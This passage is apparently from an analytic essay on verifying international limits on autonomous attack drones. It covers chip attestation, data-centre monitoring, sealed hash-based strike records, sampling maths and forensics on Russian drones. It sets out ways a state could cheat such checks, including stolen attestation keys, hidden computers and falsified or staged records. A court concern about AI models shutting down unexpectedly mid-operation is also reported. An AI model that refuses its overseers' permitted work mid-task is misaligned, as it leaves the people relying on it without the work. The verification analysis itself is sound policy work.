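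Even a perfect report only identifies the software that the chip measured. It doesn't show what that software will do over a town where it has never been used. If the drone's permission to fire comes from a settings file, the report covers that permission only if the chip includes the file in the hash. If the permission comes by radio, the report can't show whether a person sent it. Somebody would also have to open the drone to check for a second computer, because the owner could use a hidden one to fly the drone while the first correctly reported that it was running the approved program.

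In 2019 Tigist Abera and colleagues presented *DIAT*, an attestation system for machines that cooperate by exchanging data, and tested it on a drone's flight controller. Each piece of data a drone sends comes with proof of which software modules produced it and which path the program took through them. An inspector could use this proof to learn whether the command to fire had passed through the module that waits for the operator, which a plain hash can't show.

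But DIAT is designed to protect honest drones from an outsider who tampers with one of them. Under an arms agreement, the suspect is the owner, who has physical access to the drone and unlimited time. An owner who obtained the secret key could sign any report. In October 2025, American researchers showed that an attack called *TEE.fail* could extract attestation keys from current Intel server processors, given physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. Scher and Thiergart treat the theft of such keys as the main security issue when a chip reports its location, and doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

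Deciding who should make the security chip is also hard. If the drone's owner makes it, the other side will suspect that the owner kept a copy of the key. If the other side makes it, no army will want to put it in a weapon, because it might contain a hidden way to disable the drone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks that rely on features built into AI chips. The rivals could design the chip together, make a large batch, and let each side pick some at random to take apart before the rest went into drones, which is plausible for a few hundred expensive aircraft but much less so for a million cheap ones.

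### Why monitoring data centres would miss the drone

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres, because the largest models need enormous numbers of chips. Baker and colleagues propose that states declare how their data centres have been used, and that inspectors check the declarations against network traffic, power use or the chips' own logs. Inspectors would also look for hidden data centres. If every large block of computing time had a confirmed and permitted use, none would be left for a forbidden model.

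This could eventually work for large-scale AI, its intended use, although Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to evade the technical checks until much more research has been done. They define large-scale AI as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, and suggest that the practical threshold might be higher still. A drone's recognition model is far smaller. Two thousand chips running for two months, near the bottom of that range, would use 2.88 million chip-hours. Training a vehicle detector on eight chips for three days would use 576 chip-hours, one five-thousandth as much.

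Inspectors who estimate computing time from a power meter couldn't detect a difference of that size. The team also doesn't need a data centre. It could train the model on office computers with gaming chips, then run it on a hand-sized computer. In a note on possible military limits, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could spread a large training run over many sites, and think inspectors might have to watch relatively small sites. Their example of a small-to-medium site has 5,000 chips.

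A threshold low enough to catch the vehicle detector would also mean supervising universities, film studios and many individuals, including teenagers. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, reports a broader objection from sceptics, who emphasise that AI is a general-purpose technology developed by civilians.

States could introduce interviews and whistleblower protection without new technology, and neither depends on the number of chips. But Baker and colleagues consider them weak against small projects, because few people are involved and the owner can choose loyal ones. Changing how a drone attacks might take only a dozen engineers, far fewer than a frontier model needs.

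Data-centre monitoring is better suited to the large models that help officers plan strikes, because those models run on large numbers of chips. One such model, Claude, was reportedly part of the Maven system in the war on Iran. The companies that make these models have already tried to restrict what armies do with them.

### Suppliers against the Pentagon

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough to use in them safely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 27 February that the Pentagon insisted on permission for "all lawful purposes". Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, argued that the government should have the final say over how it uses the technology.

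In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full court to review the ruling.

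OpenAI had meanwhile signed its own contract with the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a ban on directing autonomous weapons among the company's "red lines". But the contract wording that OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The policy cited in the contract, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person in the loop, so the clause, read strictly, adds little to what the Pentagon already forbade. OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later loosening the directive wouldn't loosen the contract.

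OpenAI relies more on where the model runs. It provides the model only through the cloud, in data centres that the Pentagon reaches over a network, and doesn't install it on "edge" devices such as a drone's computer. It argues that its model can't power fully autonomous weapons because they "would require edge deployment".

This is true of a drone that has lost its link. The drone can't consult a data centre, and a large language model won't fit on its computer. It isn't true of autonomous weapons in general, because a weapon can be autonomous wherever the computer that selects its target is. A drone with a working link could send a picture to a model a thousand kilometres away, receive the coordinates of a parked truck and fire. The delay of a second or so would hardly matter, though it would if the target were a missile.

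Anthropic had already rejected a similar compromise. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying a report in The Atlantic, the company reasoned that the boundary between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Networks can connect drones on the battlefield to distant data centres, and an army will always want the best available connection because it improves the drones' performance. Just Security likewise expects that autonomy may come to reside more in a mesh of connected systems than in any single weapon.

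Engineers can also use a cloud model before the drone takes off. The model might label a hundred thousand video frames overnight, and engineers could use the labels to train a small model that runs on the drone without any link.

| What the cloud model does | Does it run on the weapon? | Is the weapon autonomous? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks targets for an officer, who picks one | No | No |
| Picks a target during the flight, and the drone attacks it | No | Yes |
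| Labels video to train a small on-board model | No | Yes, if the small model selects targets |

OpenAI could keep its promise about edge devices in every row of the table. Its ban on directing autonomous weapons should cover the second row but may not cover the third, where OpenAI's model directs nothing.

Running a model in the cloud has one advantage for verification, since the supplier can see it being used. The supplier has no such view when an army installs the model on its drones. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, using software that screens requests and its own security-cleared engineers. But even in the cloud, the supplier sees only the traffic to and from its model. If the model is asked which of five vehicles is a fuel truck, the log shows the question and the answer, but it may not show whether an officer read the answer or a launcher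 received it.

A rival government sees much less than the supplier. Because the full contract is not public, the scope of its safeguards remains uncertain, according to a commentary from the University of Oxford. Officials in Beijing can read OpenAI's account of the contract, but they can't inspect the logs or question the engineers. They also know that the Pentagon can use another supplier or train a small model itself.

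The dispute also suggests how the Pentagon would respond to foreign inspectors. The Pentagon treated conditions set by an American company as a threat to its operations, and an appeals court found that reasonable. The court worried that a model might stop working in the middle of a battle. That concern applies most directly to checks that can disable a weapon, such as a security chip that grounds a drone when the hash doesn't match. A chip that only reports the mismatch would be easier to accept, though the Pentagon would still have to trust that it did nothing else.

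## Proving human control after an attack with sealed records

A drone's software can be changed after the drone passes an inspection, so Altmann suggests checking after an attack whether a person ordered it. He first proposed this with Mark Gubrud in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), which sketched a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely operated and semi-autonomous ones. Armies would keep a record of every attack by the permitted weapons. An international body would hold a code for each record, which would reveal any later change to the record. Altmann described the scheme again in 2024, with a few changes.

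The scheme suits a limit on use because it deals with individual attacks, and nobody has to read the drone's software. Its main weakness is that nearly everything in the record comes from the army under suspicion.

### What the console and the weapon record

Each attack produces two records. At the operator's console, the army stores the video and other data she saw, a film of her hands on the controls, the commands she gave, and codes identifying her and the responsible commander. Gubrud and Altmann suggest keeping those codes in physical keys. The weapon won't work without the keys, and the two people must guard them at all times. The console record begins just before the operator selects the target and ends with the order to attack, or shortly after it in Altmann's later version. The weapon separately records events such as a missile launch, with the time of each.

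The army keeps both records in what Altmann calls black boxes. Beside each one sits a "glass box", a device whose hardware and software anyone may examine. It stores a hash of the record, the same kind of short code that inspectors could use to compare programs in a depot. The console's glass box also stores the time of the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and the time together a use-of-force identifier. (In Altmann's 2024 version, the identifier also includes the weapon's hash and time.)

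Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier over the radio link to the glass box on the weapon. An inspector who finds the identifier there has evidence that the console and the weapon were in contact at about the time of the attack.

The console's time stamp must be earlier than the weapon's, because an order can't cause a launch that has already happened. If a drone fired by itself at 10:00 and an officer faked an approval at 10:10, the console's glass box would stamp the approval ten minutes after the drone fired.

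The international body would register all the weapons, check that the glass boxes worked, and download the identifiers during visits. Altmann adds that a national server could collect the identifiers for the body to download over a secure channel. He rejects live monitoring of the battlefield because it could help the enemy.

In the 2013 version, the body could request an original record only with enough evidence to support a suspicion. Altmann would also let it choose attacks at random. It would wait until the data no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps for months but probably not much more than a year. The delay protects the army's secrets, but a state that broke the limit on the first day of a war could benefit for months before anyone proved it.

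Grounds for suspicion might include a weapon reacting faster than a person could, or a swarm splitting into more groups than the army could have operators for. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, would also count clues from captured drones.

### Weapons that destroy themselves

A loitering munition destroys its black box and glass box when it hits. For such weapons, Altmann proposes sending the weapon's data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would store the data and compute both hashes.

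This keeps the information but loses much of the benefit of having two records. To falsify the record of a drone that comes home, an army has to make the boxes in two places agree, whereas both hashes for a loitering munition come from equipment in the same room. Jamming may also cut off the weapon's data in the last seconds, although a drone on an optical fibre could keep sending until impact.

Altmann acknowledges that the rules for self-destroying weapons still have to be worked out. This is a large gap because many of the drones in Ukraine are one-way attack drones.

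### One attack and one altered record

Suppose the drone over the road attacks its fuel truck under the five-minute rule, which runs from designation to impact.

| Time | Event | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:36:20 | The operator watches the truck | The console's record begins |
| 09:36:30 | She designates the truck | The console stores the picture, her action and both identity codes |
| 09:42:10.0 | She orders the attack | The console's glass box seals the record and stamps the time |
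| 09:42:10.6 | The missile leaves the drone | The drone's glass box stamps the launch |
| 09:42:11.5 | The identifier reaches the drone | The drone's glass box stores it |
| 09:42:25 | The missile hits | The drone films the impact for its own record, which its glass box then seals |

The order came 0.6 seconds before the launch, as it should. But the operator designated the truck five minutes and 55 seconds before impact, 55 seconds earlier than the rule allowed.

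Four months later, the international body asks for the originals. An officer notices the problem and changes the designation time from 09:36:30 to 09:38:30, which would put it safely within the limit.

A toy hash of the six numbers in the designation time and the order time (9, 36, 30, 9, 42 and 10) illustrates the next step. The hash starts with a total of zero. For each number in turn, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the number, divides by 9,973 and keeps only the remainder as the new total.

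| Number added | Total for the original | Total for the altered record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 36, altered to 38 | 315 | 317 |
| 30 | 9,795 | 9,857 |
| 9 | 4,464 | 6,386 |
| 42 | 8,777 | 8,521 |
| 10 | 2,826 | 4,863 |

The body has held the code 2,826 since its last download. When it computes the code for the record the officer supplies, it gets 4,863, so this isn't the record that the glass box sealed. The mismatch doesn't show what changed in the record, or whether the cause was fraud or a damaged file.

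The toy hash function has only 9,973 possible codes, so a forger could keep changing some unimportant detail until the altered record also produced 2,826. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10^77 possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered record match the original's code.

The clocks need as much care as the hashes. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by more than a second a day. If the drone's clock were one second slow, it would record its launch at 09:42:09.6, before the order, and an honest crew would look guilty. The glass boxes would have to compare clocks before each flight and record the result. They couldn't rely on satellite navigation for the time, because armies jam it.

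### How many records to examine

The body can't study every attack in a large war, but it can learn a lot from a random sample. If a share f of the recorded attacks breaks the rule, the chance that n randomly chosen attacks all comply is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of recorded attacks that break the rule | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Chance of finding one in 3,000 checks |
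| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 95 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 26 percent | 95 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 3 percent | 26 percent |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of attacks, so a sample of 300 works about as well for a million attacks as for 10,000. But if 0.1 percent of a million attacks were forbidden, 300 checks would probably miss all 1,000 of them. Checking 3,000 records would very likely catch at least one. At two hours per record, that would take 6,000 hours, or a year's work for three to four people, which seems affordable for an international body.

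The formula assumes that the body chooses the records itself, from a complete list, after receiving their hashes, and that each choice is independent of the others. In practice the body wouldn't examine the same record twice, which slightly improves its chance of finding a violation when the list is short. If 10 attacks out of 1,000 broke the rule, a sample of 300 different records would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them.

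The most doubtful assumption is that an investigator recognises a breach when she sees one. If she recognised only half of them, 300 checks at a 1 percent breach rate would give her a 78 percent chance of finding one, instead of 95 percent. If the records were falsified so well that she never recognised a breach, the chance would be zero however many she examined.

Even under ideal conditions, 300 clean records support only the claim that at most about 1 percent of recorded attacks broke the rule, not that none did.

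### What anybody has built

Nobody appears to have built the whole scheme, even as a prototype. In 2024 Altmann wrote that researchers could first develop and test the glass boxes in simulations, but that later hardware tests would need states to cooperate. He added that somebody still had to systematically study the possible ways of cheating. He expects few technical difficulties, because armies already record their remote-control attacks and software for computing hashes is widely used.

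The closest related work is a "Defense AI Profile" by Tokachi Kamimura, founder of the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which develops audit standards for AI. His article *Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI* includes a demonstration program that simulates decisions about two targets. A commander rejects a strike near a school after a 70-second review and approves one on an isolated radar site after 45 seconds. The program records the eight resulting events in a hash chain, where each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. When the program changes an estimate of civilian harm from high to low, that entry no longer matches its recorded hash.

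This demonstrates the basic mechanism, but the events are invented and Kamimura calls the work a conceptual draft. The article reports that the alteration triggers two errors, although the published code would find only one, because the next entry still carries the original hash. The program also enters the commander's review times as 70 and 45 seconds without measuring them, then seals those figures as evidence. This is harmless in a demonstration, but an army could also seal review times it hadn't measured.

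The Merkle tree in Kamimura's design could improve the 2013 scheme. That scheme puts time stamps beside the hashes, so a thief who stole the identifiers could see when each unit attacked and how often. Gubrud and Altmann argue that the thief would get only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. An army could hand over that single hash each day, along with the number of records it covers. To prove later that a particular record was among a million, it would need to supply the record and 20 hashes.

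*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in July, finds no standard way for automated systems to produce decision records that outsiders can check. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds the same for flight data from small drones.

Several recent proposals would have armies keep logs for their own use. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes systems that log every report and user action. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes full logs and points at which a person must review the software's output. US Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require logging and record retention before the Pentagon deployed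 AI to support lethal targeting. The bill is meant for American oversight, and its logging clause would not give foreign inspectors access to the records.

International law may eventually require records too. Khachatryan argues that effective precautions in attack require tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) noted that the draft Geneva text would require "traceability", among other things. But the Geneva conference in November produced no treaty, so there is no international body to collect the hashes.

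Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold them in the meantime, as a confidence-building measure. Two rivals could also give each other a daily hash. Neither could read the other's records from the hash, and each would have a seal that the other couldn't take back.

### Attacks that leave no record

An army could evade the random checks by using an unregistered drone. If the drone has no glass box, its attacks aren't on the list, so the body can't pick them. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) proposes giving each autonomous robot a registered legal custodian, much as a car has a registered owner.

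Registration is practical for large aircraft, but registering the 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine expected in 2025 would have meant processing about 8,200 a day. Altmann considers the extra cost of his scheme negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. This is less convincing for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once.

The side under attack can help with verification because it knows about many of the strikes it has suffered. It could report a strike at 14:05 near a certain bridge and ask for the record. The time alone would prove little, since an army that made 3,000 attacks a day would average one every 29 seconds, and some identifier would nearly always fit. The army would have to produce an original record that matched both the bridge and a stored hash. This check works well against unregistered weapons when the victim can tell that a drone did the damage. It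 fails if the attack leaves no survivors or looks like artillery fire.

An army could also delete the record of a forbidden attack. A hash chain exposes an entry missing from the middle, because the next entry no longer follows from the one before, but it may not expose entries missing from the end. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a log for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, acknowledges that its check accepts a chain with its last entries cut off, and even an empty one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes a related problem, which is that logs that depend on trusting their operator fail when the operator is a party to the dispute.

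The remedy is for the army to send hashes to an outside party often. If the other side receives one every hour, the army can omit only the records made since the last delivery without detection.

War also destroys consoles and computers, so some originals will be missing for innocent reasons. Suppose an army loses 5 percent of its records to enemy fire, then hides another 1 percent that show forbidden attacks and claims they were destroyed too. The body would find 6 percent of the records missing and might be unable to tell which losses were genuine. Copying records to a second site would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a unit cut off from its headquarters can't send copies.

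Jamming can leave the weapon's record incomplete even when both boxes survive. Under the 2013 scheme, the console sends its identifier to the weapon after the attack. If the link fails just after the launch order, the weapon has no identifier, and a lawful attack looks suspicious. Sending the identifier with the order would largely solve this, because any weapon that received the order would also have the identifier. The trigger lock described in the previous section could then reject any order that came without an identifier.

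A homing drone could still lose its link to the operator after the order and before impact. The operator's choice of target would be on record, but the owner might have no evidence that the drone hit that target rather than another one nearby.

### Records that were false from the start

A hash can show that a record hasn't changed since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was true. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) illustrates the difference by comparing an aircraft's flight recorder with the crew's logbook. The flight recorder is trustworthy because someone other than the crew builds, seals and opens it. The logbook may be accurate and hard to alter, but trusting it still means trusting the crew. In Altmann's scheme, the glass box is closer to a flight recorder, while the cameras, sensors and black boxes that feed it are closer to a logbook.

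The army could therefore feed the weapon's glass box false data. It might show the investigator a different screen from the one the operator saw, or disconnect the signal that reports a launch. Gubrud and Altmann partly anticipated this by suggesting that the box could detect a launch independently, for example with an internal sensor that registers the jolt of a missile leaving. Investigators could also compare the drone's position data with records from other aircraft or radars. These checks make a false record harder to produce, but someone who controls the drone, the console and the other radars may still produce one.

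Staged video is a simpler trick. The drone could attack on its own while the console stored the drone's real camera footage alongside a fake film of somebody's hands pressing a button. If the army reused a stock of 50 films, a random sample of 300 records would contain many repeats, but computer-generated films could all be different. Investigators could also question the supposed operators, compare duty rosters, and check whether one person's key had approved attacks at two consoles at once. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and claim only that the evidence they propose would be difficult to forge.

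An army may not need to forge its records, because the film, times and hashes would all be genuine even if a human operator approved whatever the software proposed.

A genuine order may also cover more than one target. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes how the ten drones in the Bakhmut test attacked a selected area, with AI identifying the targets. Under Altmann's scheme, a sealed record of that launch could show that a responsible person gave an order before every impact.

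The treaty could address this problem by requiring a separate identifier for each target, with a picture of that target in the record. Investigators could then detect a breach by counting, for example if ten strikes shared one identifier. But if the treaty allowed an operator to select a group, as the American definition does, an army could describe everything in the area as one group. Improving the glass box would not prevent this, because the remedy depends on how the parties define target selection.

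### When the owner refuses

When the body asks for an original record, the state may object that it would expose a secret sensor, an informant or the tactics of a unit still at the front. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details. A Merkle tree makes this easier because the army can hash each part of a record separately. It could hand over the designation time and the film of the operator's hands, and prove that both belong to the sealed record, while withholding the picture of the target. That might be enough to check the five-minute rule, but not to determine what the missile hit.

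If a state refuses altogether to disclose its records, there is no technical remedy. The hashes prove that a record existed, but nobody can reconstruct the record from them. A treaty could count every refusal as a breach, which would remove the incentive to use secrecy as an excuse for withholding a bad record. But it would also punish states with genuine reasons for secrecy, and that might deter governments from signing.

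Altmann expects states to hand over their records because they want to demonstrate compliance. This is plausible for a state that has complied and fears a false accusation. A state that has broken the limit would probably rather argue about secrecy than hand over proof of the breach, and the other side would then have to look for evidence that that state doesn't control.

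## Evidence gathered without the owner's help

Even if an army keeps its records closed, enemy forces can film its drones in flight, record their radio signals and collect the wreckage. Kallenborn argues that checks on autonomous weapons should rely mainly on evidence like this. Traditional arms control monitors production, which works for nuclear weapons because they require rare materials and large plants. But building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have already built paintball turrets that aim themselves.

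He drew the argument from *Sherlock Drone*, a *RUSI Journal* article in which Kallenborn and Plichta present drone forensics as a new tool for armies, police forces and international security. Armies already examine captured drones to work out how to defend against them, so some of this evidence will exist whether or not a treaty requires it. But nearly every sign of an autonomous weapon could also come from something that a limit on autonomous attacks would allow.

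### Reaction times

A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a light she is expecting, and longer if she has to decide what she is looking at. A remote pilot also has to wait for the video to reach her and for her command to reach the drone. If the fuel truck comes out from under some trees and the drone over the road turns towards it within a tenth of a second, software almost certainly started the turn.

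The drone may not have selected the truck, though. If the operator designated the truck before it went under the trees, the drone could use its tracker to find it again and turn just as quickly. That would be terminal guidance, which the limit permits.

The measurement is also difficult because an observer has to know both when the truck came into the drone's view and when the drone turned. A camera filming 30 frames a second can time both events to within a thirtieth of a second, but only if the truck and the drone are both in the picture. A radar that sweeps the sky every few seconds is far too slow.

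A slow reaction is no evidence of human control, because a programmer can make the software wait two seconds before every turn. The delay would hardly matter against a truck.

### Many drones at once

Kallenborn thinks that when hundreds of drones attack together, it is unlikely that individual operators are steering every one. But an observer can't see the pilots. Most drones in the war in Ukraine still have a pilot, so a large number of drones along a whole front is weak evidence of autonomy.

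Drones may also appear to coordinate autonomously because they are following stored routes, as Kallenborn acknowledges. At a light show, hundreds of drones move in coordination because each follows a flight path loaded in advance. An army could do the same with the coordinates of a hundred parked vehicles. The attack would look like a swarm dividing up its targets, even though officers had chosen them all the night before.

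The number of decisions the drones seem to make after launch tells an observer more than the number of drones. If a hundred drones turn towards a hundred moving vehicles within ten seconds, stored coordinates can't explain the turns. If the observer also detects only eight control links, eight pilots would have had to make an average of more than twelve choices each in that time. But the observer may have missed some links.

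### Adapting to events

A drone on a stored route doesn't respond when its target moves. Seeing how a drone reacts to a target that moves after launch can therefore help an observer work out how the drone is guided, especially if it has already lost contact with its operator.

| What happens after the link fails | Stored route | Terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The truck stays where it is | Hits the truck | Hits the truck | Hits the truck |
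| The truck drives 200 metres down the road | Hits the empty spot | Follows the truck while it is in view | Follows it or picks another |
| The truck leaves and a different one arrives | Hits the empty spot | Should miss, but may switch trucks by mistake | May attack the new truck |

Most strikes probably belong in the first row, where all three kinds of weapon do the same thing. The last row is the most informative, because nobody could have selected a truck that wasn't there when the link failed. Even then, one strike isn't conclusive, because a tracker that loses its target behind a building can lock on to a similar vehicle nearby. That fault in terminal guidance looks the same as the weapon selecting a new target.

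An army under attack could create this situation on purpose by keeping heated decoy trucks under covers, jamming the approaching drones, and uncovering a decoy only after the jamming had cut their links. If drone after drone dived at the newly uncovered decoys, tracking errors would be a poor explanation. The test wouldn't work on drones controlled through an optical fibre, because jamming doesn't cut their link to the pilot.

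### Radio links

An observer with a radio receiver may be able to tell whether anyone is in contact with a drone. Radio silence was part of the evidence in Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone killed three civilians in July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

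Radio silence has several possible causes:

- The pilot is steering through an optical fibre, so there is no radio command signal to detect.
- The drone is flying to stored coordinates and needs no pilot.
- The drone is receiving commands but not transmitting, and the observer has missed the signal from the ground.
- The software is choosing the target.

Optical fibre is too common in Ukraine to ignore, but it leaves physical traces. Investigators can look for the spool in the wreckage and a glass thread across the fields behind it.

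A radio link doesn't prove human control either. The drone may be sending video to an operator who only watches, or reporting its position while its software picks the target. If the signal is encrypted, an observer can't read the commands but may be able to time them. A burst from the ground just before each turn would suggest a human pilot, whereas a drone that kept turning through a minute without commands was probably steering itself. Like reaction times, the timing of commands can indicate who was steering but not who chose the target.

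### Wreckage and flight logs

Both sides in Ukraine lose enormous numbers of drones, so investigators have many to examine. Kallenborn suggests checking whether a drone has a receiver for commands and a chip designed to run AI. He regards a missing receiver as strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously. As in a depot inspection, though, a missing receiver could also mean that the drone was sent to fixed coordinates.

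He rightly doesn't consider an AI chip conclusive, because it may serve only terminal guidance or navigation. Ukrainian military intelligence found the same Nvidia module in the Zaporizhzhia drones and in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Cruise missiles have long flown to fixed targets that people chose before launch, and a small computer could help one navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images.

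Kallenborn puts more weight on the absence of such a chip, which he calls strong evidence that a weapon lacks autonomous capabilities. That inference is reasonable for a drone that has to recognise trucks on video, but not for one like the Harpy, which detects radar signals.

Software is better evidence than parts. Ukrainian officials said the contents of the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone were not encrypted. Investigators found stored pictures of the terrain, which could have kept the drone on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. On a drone with a receiver, such code might only help a pilot lock on to a target. This drone had no antenna or fibre, so no pilot could have used the code during the flight, which makes the code and the lack of a link much stronger evidence together than either is alone.

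The evidence still comes mostly from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but this doesn't establish what the code did. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in The New York Times' article. I expect this problem to recur, because a drone that works properly destroys much of the evidence, and investigators have to rely on drones that failed to explode.

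A flight log could show more than the code, because it records what happened and when. Common open-source autopilots store flight-mode changes and the pilot's control inputs. Suppose a log shows that the pilot's last command arrived at 14:02:50 and the software first detected a truck at 14:03:20. The pilot can't have picked the truck from that drone's video, although she may have picked it earlier from another drone's video. If the log shows only that the commands stopped before impact, the drone may have been in terminal guidance, steering itself to a target the pilot had already chosen.

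Investigators often won't be able to get usable data from a captured military drone. Kallenborn notes that they can readily find reference data for commercial drones but not for military ones, which may also encrypt their contents or destroy themselves. Whoever captures a drone can also tamper with its log, and usually has a motive to do so. Copying and hashing the memory in front of neutral experts before anyone analyses it would help. Conflict Armament Research, which traces the parts of weapons found in war zones, already does the hardware side of this work.

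### What the parts of the V2U show

In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency took apart a V2U, an attack drone that Russian forces were using on the front near the city of Sumy. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency as saying that the drone's key feature is the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets".

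The drone's main computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin. It has only one satellite navigation module, from which the agency inferred that the Russians had probably stopped relying on satellites because of jamming. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* adds that the drone probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground. The drone also carries a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. Calibre Defence also lists a laser scanner, and notes that the drone makers Helsing and Skydio use Jetson computers too.

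| Part | How an autonomous weapon could use it | What else it could be for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jetson computer | Recognising and choosing targets | Terminal guidance or navigation |
| Camera | Searching for targets | Video for a pilot |
| Laser scanner | Measuring distance to a target | Measuring height or avoiding obstacles |
| Single satellite module | Reaching a search area | Reaching any destination |
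| Mobile modem | Reporting what it attacked | Letting a pilot choose the target |

These parts show that the V2U could run software that selects targets, but not that it carried such software or used it to select a target in any particular attack. The agency's statement claims more than the parts can support. The agency may have had other evidence, such as code or observed flights, but TechRadar reported that no independent source had confirmed its classification of the drone. There is no doubt that Russia has used the V2U, but it remains unproven that the drone selected targets on its own.

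The modem makes the V2U a harder case than the Zaporizhzhia drones, because a person could have used it to select the target. It may also have left evidence outside Russian control, since the mobile operator could know when the SIM card connected and how much data it sent. Video at two megabits a second would use about 15 megabytes a minute. If the card had sent only a few kilobytes before an attack, nobody could have been watching usable video over that connection. A large transfer would show that somebody could have been watching, but not that they selected the target.

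### Intercepted orders and doctrine

Kallenborn also suggests intercepting orders to use autonomous weapons or discussions of plans to use them. These intercepts can show what an officer intended, which chips and radar tracks cannot. For example, an order to "send forty over the eastern woods and let them find the vehicles" would be hard to explain as anything but an order to use autonomous weapons.

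Most orders are less explicit. "Send forty, no pilots" could refer to drones that follow stored routes, and an officer who boasts that his drones think for themselves may be repeating the manufacturer's marketing. The unit may never have carried out the order, or its commander may have sent it to mislead whoever was listening.

A government that publishes an intercept can also lose its source. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States played recordings of the pilot to the United Nations Security Council. Japan had made the recordings, and playing them revealed how well it could hear Soviet pilots. They proved that the pilot had fired, but people still disagreed about what he thought his target was. A government that intercepted an order for an autonomous attack would face a similar choice between publishing the order to prove its case and keeping it secret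 to protect the source.

Doctrine, training and organisation are easier to study. An army that plans to rely on autonomous weapons has to write instructions, train units and decide who is responsible for the weapons. A unit with a thousand drones and twenty trained operators is hard to explain if every drone is supposed to have a pilot. But the drones may be spares, or they may fly stored routes, which twenty people may be enough to load.

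Public policy is weaker evidence because it describes what an army is supposed to do. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous attacks, yet a Ukrainian company says it carried one out in 2024. Kallenborn uses doctrine as context for judging whether an accusation is plausible, and only to the extent that a state is open about it. That seems right, because doctrine can affect how suspicious an investigator is at the start but can't show whether a person or software selected a particular target.

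### Watching tests and exercises from above

Satellites are the traditional way to watch another country's weapons tests. The best commercial ones show details about 30 centimetres across. In their images, a drone with a 15-metre wingspan is about fifty pixels wide, while a small FPV drone may fill just one. A satellite can therefore photograph a test range but will often miss a small drone there.

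Observing a test range can help show whether a weapon's software selects targets. Suppose an army parks military trucks and old buses together, changes their positions before each test, and hits only the trucks. This suggests that either a pilot or the software is telling them apart. If an aircraft offshore also detects no control signals, the software becomes more likely, though a pilot could be using a fibre-optic cable, or the weapon could be following a list of coordinates. To rule out coordinates, observers would have to see the trucks move between launch and impact, but a satellite in low orbit usually has a site in view for only a few minutes.

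Armies can also hide activity from satellites. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, found that some smugglers stopped unloading ships during the 90 minutes of daytime when commercial satellites covered the ports. Others unloaded at night or behind walls of shipping containers. Many more satellites are in orbit now, but a drone test takes less time than unloading a ship, and a small test can take place inside a hangar.

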